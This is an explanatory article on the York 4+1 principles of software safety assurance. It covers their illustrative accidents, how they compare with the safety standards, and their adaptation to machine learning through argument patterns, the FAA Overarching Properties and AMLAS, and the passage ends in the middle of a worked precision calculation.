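# The 4+1 principles of software safety assurance and their extension to machine learning

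## The principles as published in 2013

The 4+1 principles of software safety assurance are five statements of what engineers must show before claiming that software in a safety-critical system, such as an aircraft or medical pump, is safe enough to use. Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, computer scientists at the University of York, presented them in 2013 at the 31st International System Safety Conference in Boston. Four principles cover the software and its requirements, and the "+1" covers how much confidence those four need. York researchers later turned the principles into a reusable argument pattern, and began publishing AMLAS, a method for software that learns its behaviour from data, in 2021.

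Software safety standards in 2013 included DO-178C for airborne software, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, EN 50128 for railways and IEC 61508, which applied across industries. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly complained that these standards differ widely in their terms and requirements, but argued that they share a small common core, "the immutable core of any software safety justification". Engineers still have to comply with the standard for their own industry. The core is meant to help them keep the purpose in view while they negotiate the details, and to give people from different industries a common reference.

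### Basic terms

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident. Kelly's 2014 lecture slides, *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, give the example of an airliner travelling down a runway at about 170 knots without braking. Whether an accident follows depends on the surroundings, such as standing water or an earth bank near the runway's end. Software cannot injure anyone by itself, but it can contribute to a hazard through whatever it controls or monitors. Kelly points out that when software does the wrong thing, the cause lies in how people designed it, whereas a warning lamp can fail at random. A software safety requirement limits a specific way in which the software could contribute to a hazard.

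Engineers set out their reasons for trusting the finished system in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) starts from the British military's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the argument to establish that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links claims to the strategies, context and evidence supporting them. GSN makes the structure of an argument clear, but Kelly warns that it cannot guarantee the argument is good.

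In supervised learning, developers collect example inputs paired with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs closely match those answers. The trained model then produces outputs for new inputs by following rules that no programmer wrote.

### Principle 1: requirements that address hazards

"Software safety requirements shall be defined to address the software contribution to system hazards."

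Analysts start outside the software, either by tracing a hazard's possible causes backwards, for instance with a fault tree, or by asking what would follow if each function went wrong. At this stage they treat the software as a black box. The result should be a list of particular software failures that could lead to a hazard, each with a requirement to prevent or limit it. Kelly's example of doing this badly is a fault tree containing an event that reads only "Control System Fails", which is too vague for anyone to write a useful requirement against.

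Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the principle with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a set rate. One fault reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was "key bounce", in which the software registers a single keystroke as several, so a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour may set the pump to 100. Unlike a demand that the software be "correct", a requirement that each key press register only once would draw attention to this fault, and a tester could check that the software meets it.

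The FDA received over 56,000 reports of pump problems between 2005 and 2009. About 1% concerned deaths and 34% serious injuries, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times. In 2010 the agency ordered Baxter Healthcare to recall its Colleague pumps, having traced some of the safety problems to software defects. The 56,000 reports and 87 recalls cover pump problems of every kind, so they don't show how often a missing software requirement was to blame.

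### Principle 2: intent kept through decomposition

"The intent of the software safety requirements shall be maintained throughout requirements decomposition."

Decomposition means turning a general requirement into more detailed ones as the design develops. Kelly uses "intent" to mean what people wanted from the requirement, including what they left unstated. Software can meet detailed requirements that all look reasonable and still fail to serve the original purpose.

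This happened at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed in heavy rain with 70 people on board. An A320 slows down on the ground with spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Using spoilers or reversers in flight can be catastrophic, so the designers began from a sound requirement, which Kelly paraphrases as no ground deceleration "unless on the ground".

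Software cannot directly detect that an aircraft is "on the ground", so the designers had to define this state using sensor readings. In simplified form, the software allowed the spoilers to deploy if there was enough weight on both main landing-gear legs, or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It allowed the reversers only if there was weight on both legs. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that also depended on the wheels spinning up. The pilots could not override the logic for the spoilers or reversers.

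The crew expected a crosswind and possible sudden changes in wind, so they came in fast and banked to the right, but they met a tailwind instead. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway at a ground speed of 170 knots, and the left leg stayed up for another nine seconds. The wheels on the ground were aquaplaning, sliding on a film of water, and did not spin fast enough. Neither condition for the spoilers held, and the pilots had no effective braking until the left leg came down at about 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres beyond it, and two people died.

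Hawkins and colleagues write that braking "was not activated", which is true of those first seconds but not of the whole landing. They also wrongly give the weight threshold as 12 tons on each leg. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, puts the load needed to compress one leg at 6.3 tonnes, so 12 is roughly the figure for both legs together. Neither error changes the lesson that the software met its specification, but the specification did not adequately define "on the ground" for a landing on a flooded runway with one wing low.

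The lesson explains only part of the accident. Leyman, an aeronautical engineer, modelled the landing and varied one circumstance at a time. With logic that triggered on one main leg and the nose leg, the aircraft would have stopped in 2,745 metres, just inside the 2,830 available. But keeping within the airline's limits for airspeed and tailwind would have cut the distance to 2,225 metres, and without aquaplaning it would have been about 2,350. Leyman concluded that it was not useful to look for a single cause.

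Hawkins and colleagues argue that the designers could not have avoided the problem by writing everything into the first requirement, because much of the detail depends on design decisions that nobody has yet made. The intent therefore has to be checked again at every level. Traceability, the record of which detailed requirement came from which general one, helps with this, but a link between two requirements does not establish that they mean the same thing. Kelly recommends "rich traceability", which also records why the designers thought the detailed version was adequate. Kelly also extends the concern to test cases, which can drift from the intent of a requirement just as a design can.

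### Principle 3: requirements satisfied

"Software safety requirements shall be satisfied."

The most familiar of the principles covers verification. Engineers must produce evidence that the software meets its safety requirements, so those requirements must be clear and detailed enough to check. Hawkins and colleagues do not prescribe techniques, since the right ones depend on the technology and the risk. They expect most projects to combine several, because testing cannot cover every case in complex software, while a mathematical proof depends on the accuracy of its model and does not show how the software will behave on real hardware.

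Their example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. They date its loss to January 1999, but the spacecraft launched on 3 January and disappeared on arrival at Mars on 3 December. These dates come from *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so the board could not prove what had happened, though it had little doubt about the probable cause.

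The lander had a sensor in each of its three legs to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could produce a false touchdown signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds, accepted two positive readings in a row as a landing, and stored that result. At 40 metres, when the software began to act on touchdown signals, it confirmed that the sensor was now reading normally but still used the stored result. The engines would have stopped, and the lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second.

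Hawkins and colleagues attribute the loss partly to inadequate testing, especially for brief false signals, and mention inadequate requirements as another factor. JPL's detailed findings give the requirements a larger role. A system-level requirement forbade using the sensor data above a set height. JPL found that engineers left this prohibition out of the software specification, and that nobody tested for it because testers worked from the specification. This was a failure of Principle 2 as much as of Principle 3. Testing also failed separately, because engineers ran a leg-deployment test in June 1998 with wrongly wired sensors and did not repeat it after correcting the wiring. The fault was found only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and saw the engines shut down.

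### Principle 4: hazardous behaviour found and mitigated

"Hazardous behaviour of the software shall be identified and mitigated."

Software can meet every requirement and still do something unsafe. Kelly calls Principle 4, which addresses this, the "sister principle" to Principle 2, since both deal with the consequences of adding detail to a design. Principle 2 concerns whether the detailed design still does what people wanted, and Principle 4 concerns whether it also does something unsafe that nobody asked for. Hawkins and colleagues write that such behaviour can come from side effects of design decisions or from mistakes made during development.

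The paper's example of side effects is an incident on a Malaysian-registered Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. As the aircraft climbed, its displays showed simultaneous warnings that it was close to its maximum speed and close to stalling. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and eventually flew back to Perth by hand.

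The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to a failure in June 2001. One of six accelerometers in the unit that supplies motion data to the flight computers began producing high readings, whereas most broken accelerometers give zero. The software excluded it, but after the power had been turned off and on again, the software no longer recognised it as faulty. When another accelerometer failed in August 2005, the unit began using the bad readings from the first.

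Hawkins and colleagues present this as an unforeseen effect of the design. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe something closer to a programming error. Early versions of the software checked the status of its components incorrectly, and other checks hid the mistake until version 4, when changes intended to make workshop repairs easier exposed it. The unit's software complied with DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and its testers worked from the original requirements, which did not lead them to try this sequence of failures. The case is a good argument for Principle 4 on either account, because testing against requirements is a poor way to find behaviour that the requirements don't cover. A feature that analysts had thought unnecessary limited the damage by comparing the readings with those of a backup unit and moderating extreme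 values.

The example of a development mistake comes from the first Gulf War, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers and injured 98. Part of the cause was that the software lost precision when it converted one kind of number to another, and the error grew with time. Hawkins and colleagues describe a conversion from floating point to integer, but in the usual account the software converted an integer count of clock ticks to a fractional time in seconds.

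Principle 4 covers only errors that could be hazardous, so developers can concentrate on those rather than try to remove every bug. Because tracing each possible error to a hazard is often impractical, Hawkins and colleagues accept general good practice instead, provided that experience has linked the practice to real safety incidents.

### Principle 4+1: confidence in proportion to risk

Under the last principle, the confidence that engineers establish in the other four "shall be commensurate to the contribution of the software to system risk". It is numbered 4+1 because it applies to all the others and governs how thoroughly engineers have to carry out each one. Kelly considers it necessary because perfect assurance is impossible. Even with unlimited money, nobody can prove that a list of safety requirements is complete, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is enough.

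Two systems illustrate this decision. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer is the only source of control in pitch, roll and yaw, so its developers worked to the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy, extensive testing and mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a computer system and a separate hard-wired system both protect the reactor. The protection as a whole needs the highest integrity, but the two systems fail in sufficiently independent ways that the computer carries only part of the risk and its software needs less evidence. If a common fault could disable both systems, requiring less evidence for the software would be a mistake.

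Judging whether a project has reached the required confidence means considering how appropriate and how trustworthy its evidence is. Evidence is appropriate if evidence of that kind can support the claim at all. It is trustworthy if people produced it with enough rigour, which depends on their independence and competence, their method and tools, and the level of audit and review. Evidence can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. For example, a code review by skilled, independent engineers may be highly trustworthy, but Hawkins and Kelly note that no review can directly demonstrate that running software meets a requirement. Years of trouble-free service are appropriate evidence only to the extent that the old environment resembles the new one.

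The least settled part of the scheme is still how much confidence is enough. In their 2012 framework for defence suppliers, Hawkins and Kelly defined four levels of assurance. For the most critical software, they asked for "absolute assurance", with no remaining uncertainty. Two years later, Kelly was telling audiences that absolute assurance was impossible to achieve.

### What the standards already contained

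Hawkins and colleagues compared the principles with DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and found the closest match on Principle 3. All three standards focus on showing that software meets its requirements, although they recommend different means. Principle 1 also appears in all three. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 connect hazard analysis to software requirements, while DO-178C relies largely on a companion standard, ARP 4754, for requirements that system engineers have already derived.

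The standards match Principle 2 less closely. They all call for traceability, but none puts much emphasis on recording why a detailed requirement preserves the intent of the more general one it came from. A project could have complete traceability records and still repeat the Warsaw mistake.

The standards address Principle 4 least well. They require developers to look for errors introduced during development, but do not clearly require hazard analysis of the software design itself. They imply that safety analysis belongs at the system level and that software developers need only demonstrate correctness against the requirements they receive. DO-178C provides for passing newly discovered safety issues back to the system engineers, but does not explicitly require developers to look for them.

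All three standards adjust their requirements to risk, as Principle 4+1 requires, by assigning software a grade, often called an integrity level. In IEC 61508 the grade depends on how much risk reduction the software has to provide, while the DO-178 family puts more weight on the severity of the consequences, and ISO 26262 also takes into account whether a driver could still control the vehicle. The grade greatly affects the amount of work required. By Kelly's count, the avionics standard sets 28 objectives for software at Level D and 66 for software at Level A. Kelly concedes that no substantial body of evidence links these grades to the risk reduction that projects achieve.

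### How immutable is the core?

The York researchers base their claim that the principles hold for every industry and project on a reading of standards and best practice, illustrated by cases they picked. They do not describe how they selected the standards, practices or cases. The principles fit three of the standards, but this is weak confirmation because the principles came from standards. The accidents are evidence that neglecting a principle can contribute to disaster, but not that five is the right number or that a project that follows all five will be safe. Establishing that would require comparing projects that did and did not follow the principles, and the 2013 paper contains no such comparison.

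The list had changed since 2012, when Hawkins and Kelly also had five principles but counted freedom from development errors as one of them and kept confidence outside the list, as a set of criteria for judging the rest. The two lists cover nearly the same content but divide it differently. Some cases also fall under more than one principle. The Mars lander belongs under both Principles 2 and 3, and Kelly uses the Warsaw landing to illustrate both Principles 2 and 4. So the argument that the principles are permanent is stronger for their underlying concerns than for their wording. It is hard to imagine a sound safety argument that ignored hazards or offered no evidence that the requirements hold. Because the principles are so general, they leave the difficult judgements, above all how much evidence is enough, to whoever applies them.

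Osborne (2024), in the York doctoral thesis *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, examines whether organisations actually apply the principles. Osborne distinguishes between software safety practice "as desired", which would give the best safety outcomes, "as required" by standards and company procedures, and "as observed" in the work people actually do. A procedure may fall short of the ideal, or engineers may depart from the procedure. These problems need different remedies, and Osborne argues that decades of attempted improvements have had little effect partly because the people proposing them had not established where the problem was.

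Osborne models each version of practice in a common notation, adapted from an existing technique for mapping how activities depend on one another, and then compares the models. For Principle 1, Osborne breaks the ideal into criteria that an assessor can check one by one, such as whether the software within the system is clearly defined, whether analysts have described the specific failure modes that contribute to each hazard, and whether each requirement is unambiguous and verifiable. Osborne applied criteria of this kind to DO-178C and ARP 4754A, and to the practice in a case identified only by a code number, and held two evaluation sessions with questionnaires. Osborne concludes in the thesis that an organisation can use the process to find what separates its current work from best practice. Hawkins advised on the research and co-wrote papers drawn from it, so it is not an outside test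 of the principles. The method also takes Principle 1 as the ideal, so it cannot measure how much safer a system becomes by meeting that principle.

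## From source code to trained models, 2013 to 2020

### The argument pattern

*Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) supplied a layout for the safety case, which the five principles do not give. The layout is a GSN argument pattern, a reusable safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. It comes from Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2013). They had drafted the main patterns in 2008, so the pattern is older than the published principles, and the close fit between the two is not independent support for either.

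The argument starts from a list of all the system hazards, which Hawkins and Kelly assume system engineers have already identified, since nobody can identify system hazards by looking only at software. For each hazard, the safety team lists the ways the software could contribute to it, and makes a separate claim that the project manages each contribution acceptably. The hazard "incorrect altitude displayed", for example, needs one claim about the software supplying a wrong value and another about it failing to pass on a value. The team also has to justify its list of contributions, often with a fault tree. This part of the argument covers Principle 1.

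Each claim has a loop below it, which the team repeats at every "tier" of the design, such as the architecture, the detailed design and the code. Under Principle 2, the team must show that the requirements and design decisions at each new tier still achieve the intent of the tier above. For example, if the display must not lose its altitude reading, the architects might add a second data source, and the team would explain why this helps meet the requirement.

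Under Principle 4, the team must then look for hazards that the new design has introduced. Two data sources can disagree, so another requirement at the same tier has to specify what the display shows when they do. Under Principle 3, the team supports each requirement with test or analysis evidence at that tier, traces it to the next tier down, or does both. When the team traces a requirement down, it repeats these steps at the lower tier.

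Hawkins and Kelly allow a team to replace some of these claims with assumptions at a given tier, but warn that this significantly reduces assurance. Principle 4+1 governs whether the risk permits this, and the team addresses that principle in a separate confidence argument. Hawkins and his co-authors point to several case studies, including a full argument for an aircraft wheel-braking system. These are evidence that engineers can fill in the pattern, but not that using it makes software safer.

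### Where a neural network breaks the loop

The loop works only if people can read the design at each tier and compare it with the one above. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers can still turn a hazard into a system requirement, and the system requirement into a requirement on the network. They then choose training data and a network structure, and an algorithm sets the connection strengths, which determine what the network does. There is no readable design tier between the network requirement and this behaviour.

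Lennon and Ashmore (2017) described the problem in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*, presented at a safety symposium in Bristol. Traditional development assumes that the structure of the source code governs how software behaves. But developers could train the same generic neural network code to perform two very different functions. A reviewer could read and approve every line and still learn little about either function, and would find it harder to trace the implementation back to the high-level requirements. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) makes the same objection for certification, which requires engineers to trace requirements to code and back.

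Code coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, also loses its value as a measure of whether testing is complete. Testers of ordinary software use it because unexecuted code may contain untested behaviour. But a typical network carries out the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so a few tests can run all of its code. Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics manufacturer, noted in slides on certifying such systems that full coverage is too easy to reach and cannot reveal unintended behaviour or insufficient data.

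According to *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), established methods also assume that a project moves from requirements through design and implementation to testing, whereas machine learning developers repeat a cycle of data management, choice of algorithm, training and checking. A safety team that waited for a stable design at each tier would have nothing to assess until late in the project.

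Lennon and Ashmore considered how engineers might enhance the 4+1 principles, along with other current methods, for what they called "non-traditional software".

### The Frazer-Nash argument

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research agency, funded a larger attempt. Frazer-Nash Consultancy, an engineering firm, led a consortium that included the University of York and the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019), including Lennon, reported its interim results in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*. In a short paper with the same title, McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) went through the principles one at a time, keeping four as written and changing the second.

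Principle 1 becomes harder to meet because an autonomous system may encounter more situations than analysts can list, which would also prevent them from listing all the associated failures. McCloskey and colleagues suggest partial specifications, which set out required behaviour without describing every case. They also warn that designs made to satisfy separate requirements can interact and produce unsafe behaviour.

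Their new Principle 2 reads: "Software detailed design shall embody the intent of the software safety requirements." The original principle refers to requirements decomposition, which suggests a hierarchy. Machine learning developers, however, work partly by trial and error, and their choices depend on one another. Adding night-time images to the training data, for instance, may call for a larger model, which may need different training settings. McCloskey and colleagues describe the result as a network of relationships, and ask developers to justify each design step as they take it.

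The new wording still addresses intent but drops the hierarchy, and it leaves open what counts as the "detailed design" of a trained model. If the design is the data and the network structure, people can review them, but neither fully determines what the model will do. If it is the learned parameters, reviewers usually cannot see any intent in them and have to rely on tests, which Principle 3 covers.

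A trained model is often hard to interpret, which limits how far analysis can verify that it meets its requirements. Where testing is the only option, McCloskey and colleagues expect a project to need a vast number of test cases, and even these could not prove that the model meets a requirement for every possible input.

For Principle 4, they want developers to record how each decision depends on earlier ones, perhaps in a formal dependency map, and to identify weaknesses in the chosen data, learning algorithm, model and evaluation criteria. In *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims*, Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues (2020) extended this by describing the development process as a flow of information between products such as datasets and models. They used this description to look systematically for points where hazardous errors could enter, and proposed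 controls.

Principle 4+1 is usually applied through integrity levels, but none existed for machine learning in 2019. McCloskey and colleagues therefore called for a confidence argument tailored to each project until engineers agreed on good practice. Two teams facing the same risk could then reasonably choose different amounts of evidence.

McCloskey and colleagues also discuss the people who supervise an autonomous system. An operator who has been watching passively may be tired or distracted when the system hands back control, or may misunderstand what it is doing. The safety argument has to address these risks, but the five principles concern software and do not cover them. The consortium deliberately kept its argument generic. It identified where the principles are hard to apply, but such an argument cannot show whether the proposed remedies work on a real system.

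### Confidence in the data and the model

Researchers at York focused on single trained components. In 2019 Chiara Picardi and colleagues published a first argument pattern, based on models that help to diagnose retinal disease. They extended it in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020). The main claim is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in a defined operating context. An ML safety requirement restates a safety requirement in terms that people can measure on a model. Good average performance is not enough, because the model can still fail a safety requirement.

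The pattern has six assurance claim points, places in the diagram where the safety team attaches a confidence argument. They cover the operating environment, the ML safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. In most of these arguments, the team lists the qualities that the item should have, then the activities meant to secure each quality, and then the evidence from those activities.

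The confidence argument for the requirements has to show that they maintain the intent of the original system requirements, and Picardi and colleagues cite the second 2013 paper for this. In one of their examples, the original requirement is that small scratches on a camera lens should not affect accuracy too much. The ML version specifies an accuracy of at least 0.98 with a scratch of up to one millimetre. Testers can check this, but the translation could lose the original intent, as the definition of "on the ground" did at Warsaw. If pedestrians are rare in the test images, a model could reach 0.98 while missing most of them.

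Training data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A tool for reading hospital scans, for example, should learn from all four models of MRI machine used in British hospitals. If systems have failed before on pedestrians pushing bicycles, the training set needs enough examples of them. Developers should also consider which of the model's mistakes matter most, since mistaking an adult for a child is less serious than mistaking an adult for a tree. They keep a log of what they changed after each round of training and why.

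A separate assurance team collects verification data and keeps them from the developers until the model is final. Developers repeatedly adjust a model in response to their own test results, so those tests stop being independent. The assurance team looks for rare and difficult cases. It may also prove mathematically, for instance, that small changes to an input will not change the output, although such proofs are often hard to relate to realistic situations when the inputs are as complex as images.

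Picardi and colleagues cite the principles only for the duty to maintain intent, so matching the rest of their pattern to the principles is interpretation. Verification corresponds to Principle 3, and the confidence arguments to Principle 4+1, although the pattern includes no scale for matching confidence to risk. Principle 4 has no branch of its own, and its nearest equivalents are the search for rare cases, the mathematical checks and monitoring after deployment. Principle 1 largely falls to the system engineers, and Picardi and colleagues call the process for generating the requirements an open challenge. They were still evaluating their method with industrial partners in 2020. The same five researchers and Yan Jia published AMLAS in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021).

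### The Overarching Properties

Ashmore later became more doubtful about adapting the principles. In *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content* (2022), Ashmore and Sharp, both Dstl researchers, argued that the principles are not ideally suited to new technologies because many people associate them closely with the hierarchical decomposition of requirements. Their paper starts instead from three ways a program can go wrong: its developers may misunderstand the requirements, expected behaviour may be missing, or unexpected behaviour may be present.

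A group convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already settled on a similar division. It began work in December 2015 and finished the current version of its Overarching Properties in April 2019. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains that they are meant to be sufficient grounds for approving any product for use on an aircraft.

A product has the property of intent if the written record of what it should do correctly and completely captures what stakeholders, including safety engineers and regulators, want. It has correctness if it does what the record describes under foreseeable operating conditions, normal and abnormal. It has innocuity if parts the record does not call for have no effect that would compromise the safety assessment. The table's pairing of these properties with the York principles is an interpretation.

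| York principle | Nearest US provision | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements address hazards | Intent | The safety assessment must exist, but the properties do not cover carrying it out |
| 2. Intent maintained | Intent | Tiers of decomposition are optional |
| 3. Requirements satisfied | Correctness | Foreseeable operating conditions are part of the definition |
| 4. Hazardous behaviour mitigated | Innocuity | Applies only to parts that the record does not require |
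| 4+1. Confidence matches risk | A constraint on how applicants demonstrate the properties | Confidence is not itself a property |

The American set leaves out the hazard analysis behind Principle 1 and treats confidence as a side condition, while the York set leaves out hardware and any desired behaviour unrelated to safety. The American set is attractive for machine learning mainly because an applicant need not divide the design into tiers. An applicant who does use tiers must have a defined way of showing that the tiers agree.

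Holloway concedes that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. Judging whether a product has them has also proved difficult. European case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in two sets of proposed criteria. The group then began to investigate requiring explicit arguments, which would bring the American approach closer to the British safety case.

### The properties applied to neural networks

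Researchers at General Electric's companies tested how the properties apply to neural networks in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) covers the first system they examined, a backup power supply for a flight recorder, in which two networks estimate a battery's condition and remaining charge. Its failure would have minor consequences. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) covers a later, hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown. The researchers assigned this system to Level A, the most demanding grade, because its failure could be catastrophic.

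In this design, three cameras each feed a separate network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight management system combines the estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The study used networks that other researchers had trained on images from a flight simulator, and the networks' results illustrate Lennon and Ashmore's point about data. A network trained on afternoon images had an error score of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. One trained on night images scored 21.6 at night and 71.1 in the afternoon. Training on all conditions reduced the night-time error to 15.7, which was still at least four times the error in any other condition.

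To argue for intent, Paul and colleagues require the written requirements to be correct, complete and verifiable. They also treat the training data as analogous to low-level requirements, which partly fills the gap between requirement and behaviour. They require the data to include all known non-adversarial variations in the input that could affect the output. But a set of examples is not a general rule, so a reviewer can approve the data without knowing how the network will treat a new image. For correctness, they require a separate dataset for checking the finished software, much as Picardi and colleagues do.

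Innocuity caused the most trouble. Its definition refers to parts of a product that the product's requirements do not call for, but engineers often cannot divide a neural network into parts with identifiable purposes. The 2023 study instead argued indirectly that if the safety assessment has identified every hazardous way the network could fail, and the requirements deal with them all, then no part of a network that meets those requirements can cause unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues called this an "ad-hoc solution".

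At Level A, even this was not enough. A network can give a wrong answer to an ordinary new image and cannot detect the mistake. The 2026 version therefore allows other equipment to handle some failures. In the runway system, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check would miss a mistake that all three networks made, which is a real possibility if they were trained on the same images.

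The indirect argument also depends on a complete list of failures, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove. Even without tiers, engineers must still search for hazardous behaviour, as Principle 4 requires. The study is not FAA policy, and Paul and colleagues say that several questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments. They do not yet know how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions, or how to assign a failure probability to a network as engineers do for an ordinary sensor.

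## AMLAS read against the principles, 2021 to 2025

AMLAS covers a single trained component rather than a whole car or hospital system. The Overarching Properties make tiers optional, but AMLAS keeps a short chain of requirements, each derived from the one before, and treats the training data as the last link. The same six York researchers wrote both of its main texts. The 2021 guidance is a manual with brief examples from several industries. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a journal article that presents the method and applies it to one hypothetical component, which finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. Neither text maps the stages to the 4+1 principles, so any such mapping is interpretation, including the last column of the table.

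### Six stages and one safety case

Each stage produces documents, data or test results, known as artefacts. The team uses these to fill in the blanks in that stage's argument pattern, and the six completed patterns together form the safety case for the component.

| Stage | Main products | Nearest principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, within a described system and environment | 1 |
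| 2. Requirements | ML safety requirements and the results of validating them | 2, and also 4 in the 2021 version |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets and a log of how the team made them | 2 and 4+1 |
| 4. Learning | A trained model, a log of development decisions and internal test results | 4+1 |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests and proofs | 3 |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results, with a log of predicted errors (2021) or of assumptions (2025) | 3 and 4 |

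The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. The argument below it has a development branch and a deployment branch. The development branch contains two claims, that the ML safety requirements are valid and that the model satisfies them. Verification results support the second claim. The arguments about data and training join that claim at assurance claim points, as in the York patterns of 2019 and 2020. These arguments give reasons to trust the model but cannot show by themselves that it meets a requirement.

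The team works through the stages alongside development and often has to go back. If internal tests show that the model fails more often in bright sunlight, for example, the developers may need to collect more sunny images. According to *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a web page from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a prototype software tool assembles the safety case automatically as a team completes the activities. This saves clerical work, but Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2013 that engineers who tick boxes can lose sight of a standard's purpose.

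### Principle 1: what the detector must do

Scoping starts from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle. The team works out what the component must do to meet them, in terms that don't depend on its technology. A missed stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed, and a false detection could make it brake suddenly and be hit from behind.

Paterson and colleagues describe how a team might turn these hazards into numbers. It first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will meet gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the team then works out how many of those frames need a correct detection for the car to respond. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away detection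 has to begin. The resulting requirements are:

- The detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of detecting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- The detector must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The paper does not show the working behind these figures, and they make sense only in combination with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a detector with a false detection rate of 1% would report a non-existent stop sign about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if the software that makes driving decisions ignores isolated detections. If testers pooled the frames from all signs, a detector could meet the 95% figure while missing one sign in twenty throughout the car's approach.

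In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to consider backup equipment, which may reduce the burden on the learned component, as the hard-wired system did at Sizewell B. They also ask the team to consider human supervisors, who may trust the machine too much. But AMLAS assumes that the system engineers have identified the right safety requirements, and records this assumption in the argument. Principle 1 applies unchanged, but most of the work it requires is done outside AMLAS.

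### Principle 2: from intent to a score

The requirements stage has to turn the component's requirements into something developers can measure on a model. This is difficult because of what Hawkins and colleagues call the "semantic gap", the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements used to build and check it. The gap is wide when software takes over perception or judgement from a person. A driving instructor does not have to explain that a stop sign half covered by leaves still counts, but somebody has to decide this for a detector and express it in requirements and data.

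McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that aims such as performing better than a human are hard to translate into concrete requirements, although requirements derived from a specific hazard can be easier. One system, for example, learned to recommend doses of drugs that raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians already knew that a sudden large change in dose was dangerous, so the researchers could count such changes. These occurred in 35% of patients under the learned policy and 2.6% under the clinicians' own treatment. There is no equally simple measure of danger for recognising a road sign.

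Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, and require at least 0.90 for stop signs. A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and developers set the threshold above which a detection counts. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more signs but also makes more false detections. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are right. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, so a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of this score over all object types, so the two are equal when stop signs are the only type.

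The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this score can fail to preserve the intent of the component requirement. Suppose a detector makes no false detections until it has found 90% of the signs in the test images, and cannot find the other 10% at any threshold. Its average precision is (0.90 × 1) + (0.10 × 0) = 0.90, which meets the model requirement. If the test images are frames taken within 80 metres of a sign, the detector misses the sign in 10% of them, twice as many as the component requirement allows.

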